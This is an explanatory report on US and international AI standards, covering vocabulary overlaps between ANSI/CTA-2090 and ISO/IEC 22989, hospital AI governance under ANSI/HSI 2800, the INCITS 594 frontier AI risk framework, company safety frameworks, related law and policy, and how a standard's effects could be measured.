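ANSI/CTA-2090 instead divides trust into human, technical and regulatory trust. Most of the list in ISO/IEC 22989 would fall under technical trust, with explainability and transparency partly under human trust. Nothing in the list corresponds to regulatory trust, although ISO/IEC 22989 discusses jurisdictional issues elsewhere.

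The word "automated" is more likely to cause confusion. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI agent as an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals". In ANSI/CTA-2090, "automated" means that a physician can still intervene. Software that sets insulin doses with no physician involved could be an automated agent under ISO/IEC 22989 but autonomous rather than automated on CTA's scale.

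### Why both vocabularies can stand

Under ANSI's *Essential Requirements*, two standards conflict only if implementing one would preclude properly implementing the other. Different definitions rarely conflict in this sense. The maker of the insulin software could call it "automated" in a document that follows ISO/IEC 22989 and "autonomous" in a manual that follows ANSI/CTA-2090. Readers of both documents might well be confused, but the company could comply with both standards.

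Two standards would really conflict only if their requirements were incompatible. For example, one might require a product to act without human approval in an emergency while the other prohibited this.

Duplication is easier to allege than conflict, since both vocabularies define many of the same concepts. After a claim of either, CTA's manual allows 90 days for the stakeholder meeting and another 30 days for a report to ANSI. CTA may then proceed to public review. The overlap did not prevent ANSI from approving CTA's revised definitions about a year after INCITS had adopted ISO/IEC 22989.

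A claim affects a national adoption sooner, because the expedited procedure must end as soon as somebody makes one, whether or not it is correct. The developer must then follow its ordinary procedures. An opponent can therefore use a weak claim to delay an adoption, but not to block it.

Europe has stricter rules than the United States for withdrawing older standards. After the European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 22989 in June 2023, the standards bodies of 34 countries had until December to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. ANSI's process has no equivalent deadline for withdrawing older American texts. This allows for specialised vocabularies, but users have to check which one a contract or manual refers to.

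### Offering an American text to ISO or IEC

Some US developers can also submit their own standards to ISO under partnership agreements. A developer must get approval from the relevant US advisory group before submitting an existing American National Standard under such an agreement. Any accredited developer that intends to offer a proposed American National Standard to ISO or JTC 1 must also notify ANSI early, even if it has no partnership agreement.

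A developer that succeeds has the first right to adopt the resulting international standard in the United States. None of CTA's AI standards appears to have taken this route. SC 42 prepared ISO/IEC 22989 itself, and INCITS adopted it. If the text had derived from CTA's definitions, CTA would have had the first right to adopt it.

### Sector standards or one international text

The main argument for an international standard is that a company can use it in many countries. Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Australia and Italy have identical versions of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that meets the American version also meets theirs, although a customer or regulator may still insist on a particular certificate. PHCPPros quotes Wael William Diab, the chair of SC 42, as saying that ISO/IEC 42001 will "enable certification, increase consumer confidence in AI systems" and support broad adoption.

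A standard that applies this widely has to be general. A bank and a maker of fall detectors can use the same management standard because it covers how they run their organisations. It doesn't specify how many falls a wristband should detect or how to test the wristband on older people.

Sector standards can be more specific, and Haresign argued that experts with practical experience in the field should develop them. Alongside CTA-2135, CTA began a project in January 2025 on monitoring predictive health AI after release. A small group can also work faster. CTA published its first definitions more than two years before ISO and IEC published theirs in July 2022, and revised its health data standard in about four months, between January and May 2023.

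The number of sector standards is growing. In 2024 CTA also began work on guiding principles for AI in sleep quality. A company whose wristband tracks both falls and sleep could soon have several CTA documents to read, along with the international ones.

The case for a single text is strongest for vocabulary, because a definition is useful when people share it. That was CTA's reason for writing one. An American glossary is worth having for terms that the international one lacks, such as "patient decision support system", but a separate general definition of AI adds little. Sector-specific standards are better for tests and performance measures, since a good test of a fall detector would be useless for a tool that reads dental X-rays.

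Readers may have to pay for both the revised US definitions and the adopted ISO/IEC texts. CTA lists the revised definitions at $80 for non-members and free for members, although it had earlier offered ANSI/CTA-2089-A free to everyone. Non-members also pay $71 for CTA-5203 and $114 for CTA-2114. The Irish reseller charges €285.94 before tax for the American version of ISO/IEC 42001. These prices are trivial for a hospital chain but not for a patient who wants to check what a company's claim of conformity means.

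ISO and IEC maintain online databases of terms, so international definitions can be easier to consult than the full standards. The free file of CTA's *AI Definitions for Health Care* is less reliable for general terms because it includes ANSI/CTA-2089 rather than the revision marked "A", so readers may be using definitions that CTA has since changed.

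## Standards for health care management and frontier AI, from December 2025

CTA's health care standards mostly concern products, while ANSI/HSI 2800:2025 concerns the organisations that use them. The Healthcare Standards Institute (HSI), an accredited organisation that writes standards for health care management, developed ANSI/HSI 2800:2025, which became an American National Standard on 17 December 2025. In June 2026 ANSI announced INCITS 594, a project on managing the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose AI systems.

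### Duties for hospital boards and chief executives

The Healthcare Standards Institute (2026) wants boards and chief executives to stop treating AI oversight as an IT project. Under ANSI/HSI 2800, the board of directors oversees AI, while the chief executive and other senior leaders are accountable for governance, execution and compliance. Censinet, which sells risk management products to health care organisations, adds that clinical, compliance, IT, privacy and risk teams need defined roles.

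These duties range from developing or buying a system to monitoring it in use. Leaders need a way to escalate problems, and audits that can detect drift in a system's performance. Other safeguards cover privacy, bias, patient consent and, where appropriate, a way for patients to opt out. HSI's announcement does not specify which of these points are "shall" requirements.

The standard covers administrative systems as well as clinical ones. A hospital might use a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and double-book those slots. The model doesn't diagnose anyone, so CTA's levels of autonomy hardly apply. But if it wrongly marks poorer patients as likely to miss appointments, they will wait longer when they turn up. Under ANSI/HSI 2800, a named executive should be accountable for this, and someone should be checking for it.

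Governing an organisation and setting requirements for a product cannot replace each other. A hospital could give its board regular reports on a fall detector, document every decision and still buy one that misses 40% of older patients' falls. A much better detector would do little good if nobody at the hospital answered its alerts.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has taken a similar approach. Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* explains that the guidance gives broad direction on an organisation's structures and processes, but does not direct the development of AI tools or validate their effectiveness. Non-binding playbooks and a voluntary certification programme are to follow. A hospital may therefore have two overlapping governance documents to choose from and still need evidence that a particular tool works.

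HSI also encourages hospitals to expect their vendors to obtain HSI certification to the standard. ANSI prohibits a standard from naming an assessor, but the ban evidently does not cover press releases. HSI has a commercial interest in its advice to hospitals, and a hospital could reasonably ask whether another assessor would do.

ANSI's *Healthcare Organization Management* (2025), the store's entry for the standard, says that organisations that implement it reduce the risks of AI. Neither the entry nor HSI's announcement gives evidence for this. HSI also promises less legal risk, which is plausible if a hospital follows its own procedures. If it doesn't, its records could help a patient's lawyer show who knew about a problem and failed to act.

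### What INCITS 594 is

The full title of INCITS 594 is "Information Technology—Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". It is a project, not an approved American National Standard. ANSI's 16 June announcement, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), gives the number as INCITS 594-202x and invites people from industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. ANSI does not appear to have announced approval of INCITS 594 by early December 2026.

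ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), a draft agenda for a conference on 29 July, refers to the "newly approved framework". This almost certainly means that INCITS had approved the project, not the framework itself, since ANSI had called for contributors only six weeks earlier.

The framework is to cover the whole process of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose systems. ANSI says it is needed because these systems' accelerating capabilities may create distinct risks to public safety and security, including advanced cybersecurity and biological threats. The announcement contains no draft requirements, so it doesn't settle the most important question about the standard, which is whether a developer would ever have to delay or stop a release or would only have to document its reasons for going ahead.

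INCITS is the accredited developer responsible for the project. Rohit Israni, who chairs its AI committee and runs CertientAI, said the framework would provide "essential guardrails". The announcement also quotes Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, as saying the standard would ensure that risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit that draws on the expertise of its member firms. ANSI gives it no formal role in the project, but it is clearly one of the main backers.

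Meserole also moderated the July session on the framework, at ANSI's Innovation Summit in Denver. The panellists were Jesse Dunietz of NIST, Kim Lucy of Microsoft and Deepika Raman of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) reports that speakers at the morning's sessions discussed how to assess risks without past data, write a standard that stays useful, and assess conformity when systems update and retrain.

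The last of these problems complicates any certificate, because an assessor who examines a model in March has not examined the version that replaces it in April. Requiring a new assessment after every update would be expensive, but without any reassessment a certificate would remain in force after its evidence was out of date. The standard will need a rule for which updates require a new assessment, such as those that make the model noticeably better at finding security flaws.

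### Why its backers want a separate framework

ISO/IEC 23894 already covers AI risk management. The argument for another document is that ordinary methods work poorly for disasters that have never happened. A maker of fall detectors can count missed falls and estimate how often they will occur next year, but nobody has a comparable record of AI systems helping people build biological weapons.

AI companies have responded with frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage the most severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) traces them to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The Forum presents the frameworks as a layer of scrutiny on top of a company's usual risk management, for cases where conventional approaches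 may be inadequate. The frameworks also have to cover capabilities that do not exist yet.

The main tool is a capability threshold, the level of help from a model that would be too dangerous without stronger protection. A company sets the threshold in advance, after describing how a disaster might happen, for example which steps in making a pathogen an attacker would find hardest. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the company must apply the safeguards it promised. Nobody can estimate the probability of such a disaster, so the threshold relies on test results that can be checked.

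*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in October 2025, compares these company frameworks with international risk management standards. It says the frameworks have concrete mechanisms, including capability thresholds, predefined risks and triggers for evaluation. Some also have channels for reporting incidents or provide for external assessment. The paper looks for ways the frameworks and the standards could reinforce each other, which lends more support to fitting thresholds into established risk management than to writing a standard from scratch.

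In its account of the summit, ANSI also describes risk assessment as well established and says that much of the remaining work is adding AI-specific considerations to systems that organisations already use. INCITS could have done this by supplementing ISO/IEC 23894 instead of writing a separate framework. A separate framework should be quicker to write because SC 42 would not have to agree to it, but developers that sell worldwide may later face an international text that differs from it.

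Companies also make different commitments in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a brief framework could score lower than a careless company with a long one. They also depend on the weights and on the assumption that practices from nuclear power suit AI. Even so, written commitments matter because outsiders can hold a company to them. A shared standard could set a minimum that every conforming developer must meet and that no developer could weaken alone, but INCITS would add little if it only collected what companies already do.

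It is hard to decide how specific the standard should be. If a clause required extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on a named test, auditors could check compliance easily, but the test might be useless within a year. Requiring safeguards when a model gives "meaningful help" to an attacker would last longer, but two developers could interpret that phrase very differently. One solution would be to put the general duty in the standard and the tests in an annex under continuous maintenance, so that INCITS could replace them more often.

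### Who will shape the framework

According to the draft agenda, the framework draws on risk management processes published by leading developers. This is partly sensible, because those companies have the most experience testing frontier models. But it also means that much of the standard's source material comes from the companies it is supposed to restrain, which have an interest in requirements they already meet.

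In 2024, INCITS's *AI* listed the officers of its AI committee, who came from CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* named a wider range of participants, including chip makers such as Intel and Nvidia, the health care organisation Kaiser Permanente and the tractor maker John Deere. The last two are more likely to use frontier models than to build them.

In its April 2026 call for members, ANSI identifies the INCITS Executive Board, which oversees more than 40 technical committees, as the consensus body, so the committee does not have the final vote. The vote therefore includes people with no stake in AI companies, although some may know little about frontier AI and defer to the committee.

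ANSI's rules on balance and public review offer some protection, but how much depends on how the membership categories are drawn. INCITS was seeking new board members in 11 categories, three of which are for producers (hardware, software and telecommunications). If each of these groups held seven seats on a hypothetical 30-seat board, each would be below the ten-seat limit for a safety-related standard, but together they would have 21 votes, enough for a two-thirds majority without anyone else. The producers might well disagree with one another, though, since a company that buys AI models has different interests from one that sells them.

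Anyone can comment during public review, but critics need time and expertise to propose better wording. The frontier companies can pay staff to do this for months, while a small civil society group may manage only one set of comments. Government experts depend less on what companies choose to publish, because NIST has voluntary agreements with frontier developers for access to models before release (NIST, 2026). Participation by these experts, and by academics like those at Berkeley, will probably improve the text more than the formal limits on seats will.

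### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to reduce this imbalance at an earlier stage by writing "zero drafts", preliminary texts that a standards body can take up and develop. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to create AI standards faster and widen participation. After asking for suggestions, it chose two topics: the documentation of AI models and data sets, and the testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI systems.

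NIST releases an outline for comment, then a fuller draft for another round. People can comment without joining a committee or attending its meetings. To become a standard, the finished text would have to go through the procedures of a developer such as INCITS, including a ballot, and the developer could change it substantially.

NIST intends the testing draft as an overarching framework to help people choose suitable tests for a particular system. It could fill a gap in the CTA standards if it led developers to explain why their test data resemble the conditions of use. The maker of a fall detector, for example, would then find it harder to rely on recordings of young volunteers.

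Industry groups have also commented on the outlines. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) welcomed the testing outline and offered the consensus that the Forum's member firms had developed. Richards (2025) commented on the documentation outline for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, and asked for standards "grounded in operational realities". Open comment makes it cheaper for everyone to take part, but well-funded organisations are still the most likely to do so.

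Schlenoff (2026), in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, reported in July, sixteen months after the pilot began, that NIST had released both zero drafts for public comment. That pace is respectable for standards work but slow compared with the development of the technology. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists a task group on the testing draft among the six groups of a NIST consortium. Schlenoff noted that no consensus standards yet existed for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and called governance designed for predictive AI "brittle" when applied to them.

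### How law and policy could give the standards force

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, can give voluntary standards legal weight. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law does not require them to conform to any particular standard, but once ANSI approved INCITS 594, a developer that ignored it would be expected to explain why.

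This could become circular if INCITS draws on companies' published frameworks to write a standard, and the companies then cite that standard in their frameworks as evidence of good practice. If INCITS adds demanding requirements, the law will help to spread them. Otherwise, developers could satisfy this part of the law by citing a standard that describes what they were already doing.

Other states have taken a similar approach. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants federal rules for AI, counted three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks by August. It also reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published proposals for federal legislation. A national standard would help these companies if it let them comply with several states' laws using one set of procedures.

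ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026) quotes the White House's March recommendation that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Congress should instead rely on industry-led standards and on existing regulators with expertise in their subjects. This approach suits ANSI/HSI 2800 and the CTA documents, which belong to a sector with established regulators. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that can write software, give medical advice and help plan a cyberattack, because no existing agency covers all of these. More would then depend on a standard like INCITS 594. The March document only makes recommendations to lawmakers and does not give any standard legal force.

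In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors might use, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

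These minimum standards do not have to be American National Standards, and INCITS 594 seems unlikely to be ready in time. INCITS could try ANSI's fast track for provisional standards, but it does not appear to have announced plans to do so. The companies and the White House could agree on a text more quickly by themselves, but the 1995 Act would not require federal agencies to prefer a text written without an open and balanced process. An approved INCITS 594 would probably qualify for that preference.

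Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, assesses the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves questions about frontier AI governance unanswered. The details of the January standards will matter more than the act of signing, because companies can most easily keep a voluntary commitment that requires little of them.

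### Measuring whether a standard works

Governments are giving AI standards a larger role before anyone has established a good way to measure their effects. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a January 2026 report for NIST, Lane found no formal or shared method for measuring how standards development affects innovation and trust. Lane also cites an earlier NIST plan that found few projects on measurement in SC 42 and none on monitoring how deployed AI systems affect society.

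Lane proposes starting with a "theory of change", an account of how a standard is supposed to produce its benefits. Evaluators would identify the inputs (such as experts' time), activities, outputs, outcomes and final goals, and decide how to measure each. For ANSI/HSI 2800, the published document is an output, a hospital that audits its AI systems is an outcome, and fewer injured patients is a goal. If hospitals did not adopt the standard, evaluators would need to find out why. The hospitals might never have heard of it, in which case publicity would help, or they might have found it unsuitable.

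It is harder to separate the standard's effect from everything else that changed. Lane recommends measuring before and after, and comparing the affected group with a similar unaffected one. Suppose harmful AI errors fell from 20 to 12 per 10,000 patients in hospitals that adopted ANSI/HSI 2800, and from 18 to 13 in hospitals that did not. Errors fell by eight among the adopters, but they also fell by five among the others, perhaps because the software got better. The best estimate of the standard's effect is therefore a reduction of three errors per 10,000 patients, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption could be wrong, because well-run hospitals may be quicker both to adopt standards and to improve.

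A hospital that starts looking for AI errors will find more of them, so an effective standard could raise the number of recorded errors for the first year or two. Evaluators would need a measure that does not depend on how carefully the hospital looks, such as an independent review of a random sample of patient records.

Lane suggests a feasibility study before any full evaluation, since randomised trials can be extremely expensive and existing data may be enough. A feasibility study for INCITS 594 would probably be discouraging, because there are only a few frontier developers, most might adopt the standard at about the same time, and the disasters it is meant to prevent are too rare to count. Evaluators could still measure intermediate steps, such as whether developers completed their tests before release and how quickly they reported incidents. They would have to start collecting these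 figures before the standard takes effect, because nobody can reconstruct a reliable baseline afterwards.
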